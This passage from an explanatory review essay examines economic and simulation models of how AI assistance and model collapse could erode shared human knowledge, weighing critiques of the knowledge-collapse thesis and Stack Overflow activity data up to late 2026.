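The AI in the basic simulation updates at every step. Collins and colleagues also tried less frequent updates in a population of critical learners. Beyond a certain frequency, updating more often made little difference. Very rare updates lowered the equilibrium, especially when the environment changed quickly. An AI that hasn't updated since the last change gives outdated answers, and everyone who relies on them has to search again.

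In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that an AI can update too quickly. They use the DeGroot model, in which people each start with a noisy estimate of the same fixed quantity, then repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to. The best shared belief would be the simple average of all the initial estimates. People converge on a shared belief, but it usually gives some estimates too much weight.

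Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone outside it. The majority's estimates should have 67% of the influence on the final belief, but under the model's formulas they have 76%, because majority members mostly hear one another and minority members hear them too.

An AI that trains on people's beliefs and reports a weighted average back to them can correct this imbalance or make it worse. Its output changes as follows:

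new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

A value of ρ close to 1 means slow updating. The training weights determine how much each group counts in the average. In the example, a weight of more than 80% on the majority always makes the final belief worse than it would be without AI. If people rely on the AI only a little, extra weight on the minority helps at intermediate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and also does harm when they hardly interact.

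A developer won't know exactly how segregated people are or how much each group relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any training weights improve the final belief across a range of these conditions. They prove that a range of weights does if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but essentially none does if it updates faster. A fast AI learns from beliefs that the network and its own earlier output have already distorted, and then feeds the distortion back, whereas a slow one retains more of the estimates people held before they influenced one another.

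The two findings are compatible because each model leaves out the problem behind the other's result. In the DeGroot model, the quantity never changes and nobody learns anything new after the start. Information can't become outdated, so slow updating does no harm. In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, information does become outdated, but there are no separate groups whose influence could become disproportionate. The simulation's critical learners also reject wrong answers, which keeps many errors from returning to the AI.

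An AI that learns from its users in a changing world would face both problems. It would need to pick up new discoveries quickly without treating its own repeated answers as new evidence. Since Collins and colleagues found little benefit from updating beyond a certain frequency, a developer might be able to update the AI somewhat less often without losing much. We can't tell from the models how much less often, because their measures of speed aren't comparable.

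The choice of whom to learn from matters too. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two topics and two groups, each with first-hand information about one topic. A local AI for each topic trains only on the group that knows about it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. These local AIs improve beliefs about both topics over having no AI. Replacing them with one global AI worsens beliefs about at least one topic, because the training weights that suit one topic don't suit the other.

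This comparison assumes that the global system gives each group the same weight on every topic. A large language model that learned medicine mainly from doctors and farming mainly from farmers would behave more like a set of local systems. The result is therefore a stronger argument against weighting everyone's beliefs equally on every topic than against having one large system. It also differs from Rogers' paradox, because people in the DeGroot model never choose between copying others and finding things out for themselves, so AI can distort their beliefs even if it doesn't reduce anyone's effort.

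### Models in which people end up worse off

In Rogers' equilibrium, the average payoff returns to its level before anyone copied. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes conditions under which it falls below that level. In the paper's model, pairs of people produce something together and share the benefit. Each person can do the work, use AI or do nothing, and people imitate those who earn more. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work, but the quality of AI declines as more people use it, because it increasingly trains on AI output. This decline is known as model collapse.

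In their illustration, two people who both do the work each earn 2.5. The first person to use AI earns 3.0, so others follow. If model collapse is strong, AI use spreads to half the population, and everyone then earns 2.25. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI lowers the average payoff whenever people would do a task if AI were unavailable and some still do it themselves at equilibrium.

The result is worse than in Rogers' model because people who do the work themselves suffer too. If a partner contributes mediocre AI output, they share the loss, which doesn't happen to Rogers' individual learners.

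The conclusion depends on how fast AI quality declines. If it declines only slightly, everyone uses AI, and they are better off as long as the effort saved exceeds the loss of quality. AI also helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise do, even if model collapse is strong. Baumann and colleagues assume the decline in quality rather than measuring it.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, find a similar conflict in knowledge that accumulates. They start from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2004 model, in which people copy the most skilled person they can find. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few happen to do better, and the next generation copies them. Progress therefore depends on how much results vary as well as how good they are on average.

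Zhong and colleagues assume that AI raises the average result but reduces variation. In their main comparison, people who let AI produce most of the work halve both their typical shortfall and the variation in their results. People who use it for advice reduce the shortfall by 20% and the variation by only 5%. Populations that let AI produce most of the work lead at first, but those that use it for advice overtake them after 18 generations.

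When everyone mixes freely, people copy whichever approach currently gives better results, so letting AI do the work becomes the dominant approach. But using AI for advice can prevail if people interact mainly within their own group, because groups that keep more variation eventually do better than the others. As in Rogers' model, what benefits each person differs from what benefits the population, but here the population loses future improvements. The size of that loss would depend on how much AI narrows the range of what people produce.

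## The view that good AI advice can exhaust shared knowledge

In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, the decline stops by itself because people go back to individual learning once the AI is wrong often enough. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes conditions under which people don't go back. In its model, the AI's advice is accurate and never gets worse, but people who have it stop learning for themselves, and their learning also supplied the shared knowledge that made the advice usable. The worst outcome is knowledge collapse, a lasting state in which general knowledge, meaning knowledge useful to a whole community, has fallen to zero.

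The phrase "knowledge collapse" is older than this model. Peterson's *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025), first circulated in 2024, used it for a narrowing of what people know. Large language models tend to give answers from the centre of the range in their training data, so people who rely on them see less of the unusual material at the edges. In Peterson's model, people choose between traditional ways of learning and a cheaper, AI-assisted one. With a 20% discount on AI-generated content, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. People can avoid this if they think rarer knowledge is worth seeking out. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a larger loss, in which common knowledge disappears too.

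### What a doctor learns from a patient

A doctor choosing a treatment needs general knowledge, such as how diseases develop and which drugs work, and context-specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms and physical condition. The two are complements because each is worth more when combined with the other. An accurate account of the symptoms does little to help a doctor who misunderstands the disease. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. General knowledge may have some value by itself, since a doctor who knows basic medicine can offer rudimentary treatment without a careful examination.

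A doctor who works through a difficult case finds out what is wrong with the patient and also learns a little about the disease that other doctors could use. This contribution to medicine is a learning externality. It is too small to noticeably improve the doctor's own decisions, so it doesn't influence how hard the doctor works.

Acemoglu and colleagues model agentic AI, meaning systems that give recommendations tailored to the user's own case. Such a system gives the doctor information about the patient, so the doctor has less reason to investigate. In the basic model, agentic AI adds nothing to general knowledge, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the internet and other existing tools already pool it well.

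General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Each generation of doctors inherits, without effort, whatever earlier generations pooled, so collapse in this model happens because the profession stops finding out what has changed, not because students neglect their textbooks. Eventually the inherited knowledge no longer fits the world.

### The equations

Acemoglu and colleagues treat a decision as two guesses, one about the general state of the world and one about the case at hand. They measure each kind of knowledge by its precision, which is higher when the typical error is smaller. Write P for the chance that a guess is close enough to count as right. Under the model's normal distribution of errors, P is 0 at a precision of 0, 68% at 1, 84% at 2 and 92% at 3. In slightly simplified notation:

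payoff = B·P(X) + C·P(X)·P(Y) − e^α/α

X is the precision of general knowledge, which is the community's stock, and Y is the precision of what the doctor knows about the patient. B is the value of getting only the general part right, and C is the extra value of getting both right. B and C add up to 1. The complementarity is in the middle term, where a low P(X) reduces the value of even a perfect reading of the patient. The last term is the cost of effort e, and α, which is greater than 1, determines how steeply that cost rises. The doctor's knowledge of the patient has three sources:

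Y = y + m·e + τ

Here y is the precision a doctor has before looking, m is how much each unit of effort reveals about the patient, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The doctor increases effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

C·m·P(X)·P′(Y) = e^(α−1)

P′(Y) is how much slightly more precision raises the chance of being right about the patient. It shrinks as Y grows, so accurate AI advice lowers the gain from effort. P(X) is on the left because general knowledge makes learning about a patient more worthwhile. The value of the doctor's findings to other doctors is not included because the doctor earns nothing from it.

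Those findings matter only for the next generation's stock:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ·I·e) + Σ²

The doctors add λ·I·e to the current stock, X(t), where λ is how much general information each unit of effort e yields and I is the size of the community that pools its findings. The reciprocal of a precision is a variance, which measures uncertainty, and Σ² is the uncertainty that change in the world adds before the next generation starts work. If the world never changed, Σ² would be zero and the stock could never shrink, so the problem exists only in a changing world, as in Rogers' model.

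### One round of the loop

As a numerical example, suppose that B = 0, C = 1, y = 1, m = 10, λ·I = 10, Σ² = 0.2 and α = 1.2. These values are invented, so only the pattern they produce matters. Without AI, the stock settles at X = 2.02. Doctors are right about the general part of a case 84% of the time and about the patient 88% of the time, and their payoff is 0.66.

Doctors now get an AI with τ = 2. A doctor who makes no effort is right about the patient 92% of the time, up from 68%. The first bit of effort improves that chance only about a fifth as much as before, so doctors cut their effort to 8% of its old level. Their payoff rises to 0.78 because they judge patients more accurately and work much less.

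But the old level of effort had replaced general knowledge exactly as fast as change made it obsolete. With much less new knowledge being added, X falls to 1.49, and the next generation is right about the general part only 78% of the time. A correct reading of the patient now leads to a good decision less often, so these doctors have even less reason to investigate. They cut effort to about 6% of the original level, and X falls again.

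Over the next three generations the payoff drops to 0.71, 0.67 and 0.63, so the fourth generation to use the AI is worse off than doctors were without it. After ten generations, doctors get the general part right about half the time, even though the AI's advice about patients is as good as it was at the start.

Given the shared knowledge it inherits, each generation does better with the AI than without it. Relying on the AI is therefore not a mistake by that generation's own standards, but it harms later generations.

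### When the decline becomes a trap

With α = 1.5 instead of 1.2, the same AI does far less damage. The share of cases in which doctors get the general part right falls from 87% and settles at 78%, and the payoff falls from 0.74 to 0.73.

The difference comes from the effort elasticity, which is how sharply people cut their own learning effort when its private return falls. In this model it equals 1/(α − 1), so it is 5 when α = 1.2 and 2 when α = 1.5. If the return halves, effort falls to 1/32 of its former level when α = 1.2 and to 1/4 when α = 1.5.

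Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the dividing line is α − 1 = 1/4, an elasticity of 4. Suppose a community has very little general knowledge, and its stock shrinks to a quarter of what it was. For small stocks, P(X) is proportional to the square root of X, so the return to effort halves. However, a smaller stock also takes less effort to maintain. Change removes about Σ²·X² per generation, so the effort needed falls to 1/16 of what it was. With α = 1.2, actual effort falls to 1/32, which is further than the effort needed, so the stock keeps shrinking. With α = 1.5, actual effort falls only to a quarter, so the stock recovers.

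When α − 1 is below 1/4, collapse is therefore locally stable, so a community that comes close to it will collapse completely. When α − 1 is above 1/4, the community is less elastic and has no tipping point. As long as it has some general knowledge, however little, it builds back to a single high-knowledge state. AI still lowers the level of knowledge in that state, which approaches zero as AI accuracy increases without limit.

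The figure of 1/4 depends on the assumption that general findings shrink in proportion to effort. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider findings proportional to e^β, which changes the figure to β/4. With β = 0.5, halving effort would reduce general findings by only 29%, and a community with α = 1.2 would no longer be at risk of a trap.

### How accuracy changes the odds

Even when a trap exists, a community with plenty of general knowledge may avoid it. The table uses the earlier values, with α = 1.2, and describes AI advice by how often a doctor who makes no effort would be right about the patient. A community slides into collapse when the chance of being right about the general part is below the tipping point.

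| Right about the patient with no effort | Long-run effort, compared with no AI | Right about the general part, if knowledge survives | Tipping point | Long-run payoff, if knowledge survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 100% | 84% | below 0.1% | 0.66 |
| 78% | 67% | 81% | 0.6% | 0.67 |
| 84% | 36% | 75% | 4% | 0.64 |
| 89% | 6% | 57% | 28% | 0.50 |
| 92% | – | collapse from any start | – | – |

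More accurate AI raises the tipping point below which knowledge collapses, so a community that could once have rebuilt its knowledge from almost nothing now needs a substantial stock to do so. It also lowers the high-knowledge state until the two meet. In this example, they meet slightly above the fourth row, where doctors still get the general part right about 44% of the time. With any further gain in AI accuracy, no positive level of knowledge can sustain itself, and the long-run value drops from 44% to zero.

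The long-run payoff peaks at an intermediate accuracy of AI advice. At first, better advice and saved effort outweigh the loss of general knowledge. Later improvements add less because doctors already read most patients correctly, and the loss becomes more serious because general knowledge is more valuable when it is scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the payoff has a single peak if people start out knowing enough about their own case. For some parameter values the peak is at zero, so any AI advice lowers the payoff. They also consider whether a regulator should cap the accuracy of AI advice.

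### Pooling what people find

Increasing I, the number of people who pool their findings, always helps in this model. Each unit of effort adds more to the stock of shared knowledge, and a larger stock makes effort more worthwhile. The high-knowledge state rises, the tipping point falls, and the community can use more accurate AI without exhausting its shared knowledge.

The protection grows slowly with community size, though. In large communities, the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain rises roughly in line with 2(α − 1)·ln I. With α = 1.2, each tenfold increase in the community raises that limit on τ by about 0.92. The accuracy that maximises the payoff approaches 1/α of the limit, or about 83% for the same α.

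AI might also improve pooling, for instance by making scattered findings easier to locate. Acemoglu and colleagues let pooling grow exponentially with AI accuracy (τ) and find that very accurate AI still drives general knowledge towards zero if that growth is slow enough. With α = 1.2, this happens when each additional unit of τ multiplies pooling by less than about 12. With α = 1.5, people cut their effort less sharply and the threshold falls to about 2.7, so better pooling can more easily prevent the loss. If AI produces some general knowledge of its own, the stock stops falling before it reaches zero.

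A larger I means that more people's first-hand findings enter the pool without distortion, which an actual AI system may not achieve. In the DeGroot model from the previous section, Acemoglu and colleagues found that an AI that updates too quickly can feed its own distortions back to people. The result that pooling always helps therefore applies to undistorted pooling, not to every technology that collects what people say.

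### The claim that collapse is certain

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, report that within days of the paper's release, people on social media were presenting it as mathematical proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. But under the theorem, knowledge collapses from every starting point only if the effort elasticity is above 4 and the advice is more accurate than a certain threshold. If the elasticity is above 4 but the advice is less accurate than that, the outcome depends on how much the community knows at the start.

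Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical. They do not estimate the elasticity for any group, and Kallel and El Louadi consider it the most important unknown. An elasticity of 4 means that people cut their effort by about a third when the return to learning falls by 10%, which is a strong response. That may be realistic for something people learn only when they have to, but it may be much too high for people who enjoy the subject or need a licence to practise.

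In the model, more accurate AI is worse for society only beyond the peak, not always, as another popular version of the view holds. Kallel and El Louadi think it implausible that accuracy does harm from the start, but the proofs don't rule this out, so measurement would have to settle the question.

Their own summary adds a step that isn't in the basic model. They say AI recommendations become less reliable as general knowledge erodes, because AI draws on that knowledge. This is plausible, and Acemoglu and colleagues also say that AI needs human discoveries as an input. But in their equations the reliability of AI advice, τ, stays fixed, and collapse happens anyway. This makes the argument stronger, because making AI advice more reliable would not answer it.

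### Decline that stops and decline that feeds itself

In Rogers' model, exploration becomes more attractive as explorers become scarce, so it has a floor.

Le calculates this floor for a population that can ask an AI trained on what people write. If u is the chance that a fact changes between one AI release and the next, c is the cost of finding out as a share of the benefit of being right, and the AI copies its training text faithfully, then the share of that text that must come from people who found out for themselves is:

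f = u·(1 − c) / (c·(1 − u))

With u = 5% and c = 30%, f is about 12%. If u doubles to 10%, f rises to about 26%. Text written by AI doesn't lower the requirement, so if half of the training text comes directly from the AI, about 25% of people have to find things out for themselves to supply the same 12%.

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, scarcity has the opposite effect, and the return to effort is lowest when the community most needs people to learn. If doctors' chance of being right about the general part falls from 84% to 20%, a given improvement in their reading of a patient is worth less than a quarter as much.

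The two models differ in what a person can achieve alone. Rogers' individual learners need nobody else's knowledge and benefit directly from what they discover. In the other model, a doctor can't rebuild general knowledge alone, however valuable it has become, and can't make good use of context-specific knowledge without it. If one laboratory could restore a large part of the general knowledge and benefit from doing so, people would again explore more when knowledge became scarce, as they do in Rogers' model.

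### Which kinds of knowledge are at risk

Some knowledge consists of separate facts that anyone can check, such as a shop's opening hours or the price of a train ticket. Someone who has forgotten every other shop's hours can still read the sign on the door. Le's model treats facts as independent in this way. The decline in this kind of knowledge should be limited, because people will start checking if an AI gives the wrong hours often enough.

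Medicine fits the complementarity assumption much better, since doctors interpret each case using a large body of shared knowledge. But Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training keeps medical learning from falling very far, which lowers the effort elasticity. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, calls such learning "sticky" and predicts that AI will erode collective knowledge in these professions without eliminating it. Effort that no licence requires, such as pursuing an unusual case after the AI has suggested a workable treatment, is probably more vulnerable.

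Programming has features of both models. A programmer can find out alone whether code works by running it, as in Rogers' model. But understanding why a rare bug occurred often depends on what other programmers have worked out and written down. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an engineer who fixes such a bug gains mostly from getting the system running again, and little from writing a clear public explanation. AI could therefore leave programmers well able to repair their own systems, but with fewer explanations to help them solve the next unfamiliar bug.

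Personal investing may come closest to the conditions for a trap. A good choice depends on how markets work and on a person's income, plans and tolerance for risk. Markets change, nobody has to pass an exam before buying shares, and many people would probably stop reading about finance if an AI chose well for them. But investment firms earn money by understanding markets better than their competitors, and they would gain more from research if everyone else stopped doing it. What they learn would add to general knowledge only if they shared it.

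## The view that people will keep exploring

Like investment firms, other people will still have reasons to find things out after AI has made it unnecessary for most people. Scientists want credit for discoveries, doctors want to avoid being sued for carelessness, and some people enjoy a hard problem. In the knowledge-collapse model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people learn only to improve their own next decision, and when AI saves them some of that learning, they don't learn anything else instead. Critics of the model expect people to cut their effort less sharply than it predicts, and to put much of the effort they save into other discoveries.

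### How sharply people cut their effort

In the most detailed critique, Kallel and El Louadi consider effort elasticity the model's most important unmeasured quantity and doubt that one number can describe everyone. Licensing, legal liability and reputation keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning, but someone who learns only to get through a task may stop once AI can do it. Some fields might therefore be at risk of collapse while others are safe.

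The objection is right about the trap, which exists only when the elasticity is above 4. But more accurate AI lowers general knowledge at any elasticity, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even below 4, the long-run payoff approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit. A low elasticity does make the loss from a given AI much smaller, as in the earlier medical example.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that AI could make people's remaining effort more productive. An assistant that helps a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report may add to shared knowledge even if the doctor investigates less. In the medical example, doctors with an elasticity of 5 at first cut their effort to 8% of its old level, so each unit of effort would have to contribute more than 12 times as much to maintain the stock of knowledge. With an elasticity of 2, they would cut it to 38%, and each unit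 would have to contribute slightly under three times as much. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this argument. They let AI improve the pooling of findings, but this prevents the loss of knowledge only if pooling improves fast enough.

Kallel and El Louadi consider their most fundamental objection to be that the model assumes a fixed set of kinds of knowledge. They distinguish knowing facts, knowing procedures, understanding causes, and knowing how to learn and judge. AI replaces facts and routine procedures most easily and judgment least easily, so a single measure of knowledge could record a loss of facts and procedures but miss a gain in judgment. Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that judgment can't replace missing information. A doctor may be excellent at spotting doubtful recommendations and still know nothing about a new disease that nobody has investigated.

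### Where the saved effort goes

The economist Askitas expects human judgment to remain essential and asks how people will reallocate their attention and expertise. The hopeful answer is that they will move to harder problems. A programmer who no longer spends afternoons on routine bugs could investigate one that AI can't fix, and publish the explanation.

Better tools can also encourage people to look into more things. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) describes how its author checks many more cited articles now that he can find them online from his desk instead of walking to the library stacks for each one. The philosopher May similarly argues that AI is corrosive when people stop thinking, but that people who keep their own judgment can use it to follow trains of thought they would not otherwise have entered. In both cases, technology makes individual learning easier, which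 in Rogers' model raises the average payoff, unlike easier copying.

Workplace studies show that AI can save a lot of effort. Kallel and El Louadi cite Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who found that customer-support agents resolved issues faster with help from a language model, with the largest gains among less experienced agents, and Noy and Zhang (2023), who found that professionals using AI completed writing tasks faster and better. We can't infer from these gains in speed what happens to shared knowledge. A support agent who finishes a case early might write up an unusual fault for colleagues, or might take the next call.

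We can use the model's assumption that findings are proportional to effort to calculate how much reallocation it would take. Suppose people redirect a share s of the effort that AI saves them, and each redirected unit yields r times as much general knowledge as it did before. Shared knowledge then stays at its old level only if:

s·r ≥ 1

People must put half of the effort they save into the new work if it is twice as informative as the old work, and all of it if the two are equally informative.

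Kallel and El Louadi say that the model's central mechanism would fail if people systematically redirected their effort in this way. Acemoglu and colleagues don't include a second task in the model that people could move to. They could reply that harder problems also require general knowledge, so people would have less reason to work on them as that knowledge declined. They could also reply that AI might soon give good advice on those problems too.

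Money may also draw the saved effort away from shared knowledge. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Fetzer argues that the danger is greater than the model implies. He says financial markets reward predictions about particular people and situations, which firms can own and sell, but give too little reward for checking claims, repeating studies and reasoning in public. He doesn't measure this effect, but it is plausible.

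People might also return to their old work if AI got worse. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models an economy in which AI displaces workers at first, but the displacement partly reverses as AI-generated data lowers the quality of later systems' training data. This reversal depends on AI becoming less useful. In the knowledge-collapse model, the advice stays accurate, so people have no such reason to go back. A partial return may not be enough either. In the illustration by Baumann and colleagues, half the population still does the work without AI, and everyone is worse off than before.

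### Curiosity, status and duty

In *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, the pseudonymous writer neosimbionte argues that people have always learned out of curiosity, vanity, boredom and competition as well as for efficiency, and that they admire those who master something difficult. If AI makes competent answers easy to get, difficult human skills may bring more status because they are rarer. People would then keep much of their motivation to learn even if learning became less useful in practice.

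Even weak motives of this kind could prevent a complete collapse. Suppose every doctor in the collapse example kept up a tenth of the old effort out of interest or duty, whatever the AI could do. General knowledge would then settle at a level where doctors get the general part right 62% of the time, instead of falling to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they say professional standards in medicine keep learning from falling below a minimum.

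But these motives only help if they lead people to discover something new. Some of neosimbionte's examples are handmade books, slowly fermented food and live performance, which can keep old skills alive without anyone learning how the world has changed. Much professional training likewise covers what the profession already knows. A trainee who works through a solved case is learning individually but isn't exploring, because others already have the answer. Scientific credit is more useful because it rewards being first. The essay gives no evidence of how strong these motives are, and warns that schools and employers could weaken them by rewarding convenience.

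### Whether a minority of explorers is enough

Everyone in the knowledge-collapse model is identical, and each generation makes one decision about effort before the next takes over. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects that the model leaves out older people with decades of experience. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes's research on how women past childbearing age help their dependents survive. In every human population studied, these women make up about a third of adult women and remain economically productive.

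Robbins argues that experienced people can do the same for knowledge. They work for the sake of their dependents, apprentices and reputation, so AI that answers a novice's questions doesn't remove their reason to work. According to Robbins, even a small fraction of such people would keep general knowledge from falling to zero.

We can check this with the medical example. Suppose that a share z of doctors keep investigating as hard as they did before AI, while the others choose their effort as before. If e₀ is the effort before AI and e is what the other doctors now do, each generation adds this much to general knowledge:

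new findings = λ·I·(z·e₀ + (1 − z)·e)

The table uses the values that led to collapse from any starting point, with an elasticity of 5 and an AI that reads patients correctly 92% of the time. All doctors, including those who keep exploring, see the AI's advice.

| Doctors who keep exploring | Right about the general part in the long run | Payoff of the other doctors | Payoff of the explorers |
|---|---|---|---|
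| None | 0% | 0 | – |
| 1% | 41% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 75% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Everyone, before AI | 84% | – | 0.66 |

Robbins is right that a small minority of explorers prevents a complete collapse, but about a quarter of all doctors must explore for the others to be as well off as they were before AI. Acemoglu and colleagues had already shown that a steady supply of knowledge from AI-generated data would keep general knowledge above zero, but that more accurate advice would still reduce it. The same is true of a steady supply from people, though the loss has a limit. If 10% of doctors explore, the share who are right about the general part never falls below about 62%, however accurate the AI becomes.

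The explorers always have a lower payoff than the other doctors. If people imitated whoever did best, as in Rogers' model, the number of explorers would shrink. They therefore need some other support, such as salaries or the loyalties that Robbins describes. Experienced doctors might also learn more from each case, and then fewer of them would be enough.

The figures also assume that everyone benefits from what the explorers find. If only a tenth of their findings reached other doctors, having 10% of doctors explore would do no more good than having 1% explore and share everything. AI could worsen this problem if it gave rare expertise too little weight. In a separate model of AI aggregation by Acemoglu and colleagues, replacing AIs that each specialise in one topic with a single global AI worsens beliefs about at least one topic.

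Older people also have to find out what has changed, not just pass on what they know, because each generation in the model already inherits existing knowledge without effort. Under one of Robbins's proposals, senior practitioners would do this by checking AI output in their field over long periods and updating standards to reflect the failures they find. But novices will eventually have to take over this work, and Robbins notes research suggesting that automating entry-level work can interfere with how experts pass on tacit knowledge. An older generation may therefore protect shared knowledge for a few decades but be unable to train its replacements.

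### Earlier alarms about lost thinking

People have often worried that a new technology would weaken their minds. Kallel and El Louadi cite Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Printing, the telephone and the internet caused similar worries. Yet writing extended human memory, printing brought knowledge to many more people, and calculators left mathematicians with higher-level work. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that so many failed predictions should make us less confident in the latest one.

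They also point out that the comparison with earlier tools is weak because those tools mostly stored or transmitted the results of reasoning, while agentic AI can do the reasoning itself. A doctor who consults a medical book still has to diagnose the patient, and someone using a search engine still has to work out which page applies. A calculator gives an answer, but someone has to know which sum to do. Satellite navigation is a closer comparison because it tells drivers where to turn. But drivers who lose their sense of direction don't make the map less accurate, because other people survey the roads. In the knowledge-collapse model, the people who stop learning are the ones who kept the shared knowledge up to date.

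Earlier technologies may also have done more harm than this history suggests. Krugman, also an economist, says learning deteriorated sharply when smartphones arrived, and expects AI to make the damage much worse. The timing alone can't show that smartphones were the cause, and a society's shared knowledge can grow even while its students learn less. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) is more qualified. It discusses evidence that handing thinking over to AI can make it harder for people to acquire skills and can weaken the skills they have, depending on how they use it, but it also considers whether basic cognitive abilities might be more resilient.

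### Measuring the fall in effort and its destination

Kallel and El Louadi propose studying teams, firms or jurisdictions that get capable AI assistants at different times. Researchers would compare how much people contribute to shared repositories and how often they publish explanations before and after the assistants arrive. They would need to distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop entirely, because Kallel and El Louadi think the second group matters more for collapse. They would also need to look beyond public websites, since people who leave a forum may continue its discussions in private chats or on a company's internal pages.

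This would show how far contributions fall but not directly give the elasticity in the model. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response to more accurate AI, while Acemoglu and colleagues define it as the response to a lower return on effort. Suppose people halve their effort after getting an AI assistant. If the return on their effort also halved, the elasticity is 1, far below the level at which a trap can exist. If the return fell by only 10%, the elasticity is about 6.6, well above that level. Researchers therefore need to measure the return on effort as well, over a period long enough for habits and professional norms to adjust.

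In the basic model, knowledge can collapse without AI advice getting worse, so good advice can't rule out a collapse. Another of Kallel and El Louadi's proposed tests would therefore be inconclusive. They expect AI advice to deteriorate eventually in fields that pass the threshold, and say that it would be a serious problem for the model if it didn't.

Researchers would have to track what people do with the time they save and how much of the result others can use. In the example, redirected effort with s·r = 0.3 would have the same effect on general knowledge as a minority of 30% who keep exploring. If s·r is close to 1, shared knowledge holds up no matter how sharply people cut their effort on the original task. If s·r is close to zero and no committed minority keeps exploring, the elasticity determines whether knowledge settles at a lower level or can collapse.

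## Whether people now contribute and explore less

Researchers can rarely observe people exploring, so they count what people publish, such as questions and answers on programming sites, edits to encyclopedia articles and comments on shared code. Since ChatGPT's release, one of these counts has fallen almost to zero, while others have barely changed. Even a steep fall is hard to interpret, because people who stop posting may still investigate in private.

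### Stack Overflow in the first six months

Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, was already shrinking when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The weekly number of questions and answers had fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect by including part of this older decline.

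*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less to gain from ChatGPT or less access to it. Two of the sites covered university- and research-level mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled badly. The other two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, since ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and was down about 25% by the end of April 2023.

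The 25% figure covers questions and answers together. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, an estimate that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used a different statistical comparison and found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Burtch, Lee and Chen found no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site.

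In the comparison by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, posts by first-time users fell least, by 8%. Posts by people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts fell by just over a fifth, and posts by people with more than 100 fell by about 15%. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking, perhaps because a good answer earns less recognition on a site with fewer visitors. Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp fall among new users. Researchers have not settled which finding is right, and it matters for the site's future because new users eventually replace the old ones.

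### The count up to late 2026

The decline has continued far beyond the period of these studies. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the following counts from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

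Programmers asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, compared with 109,120 in the month of ChatGPT's release, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The monthly figures are approximate. For December 2025, PPC Land reports 3,314 questions, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 and KIberblick reports 4,166. The database leaves out deleted questions, and its counts change with the date of the query. These differences don't affect the overall pattern of decline.

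The older decline explains only part of the fall. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of new questions on the site fell by an average of about 141,000 each year. If that pace had continued, the site would have received about 912,000 questions in 2025, more than eight times the actual number.

It is harder to say how much of the rest is due to AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison in May 2023 because capable AI systems had since reached Russia and China and become much better at mathematics, so no unaffected sites were left to compare with. Many users also blame moderators who close questions quickly and treat beginners harshly. PPC Land mentions research in which 49% of 968 sampled posts by new users were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But this problem is much older than ChatGPT, and the site still received 1.3 million questions in 2022. People also leave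 a shrinking site because there is less point in asking where few people answer. AI probably started the collapse, but we can't assume that every missing question went to a chatbot.

### Wikipedia and open-source software

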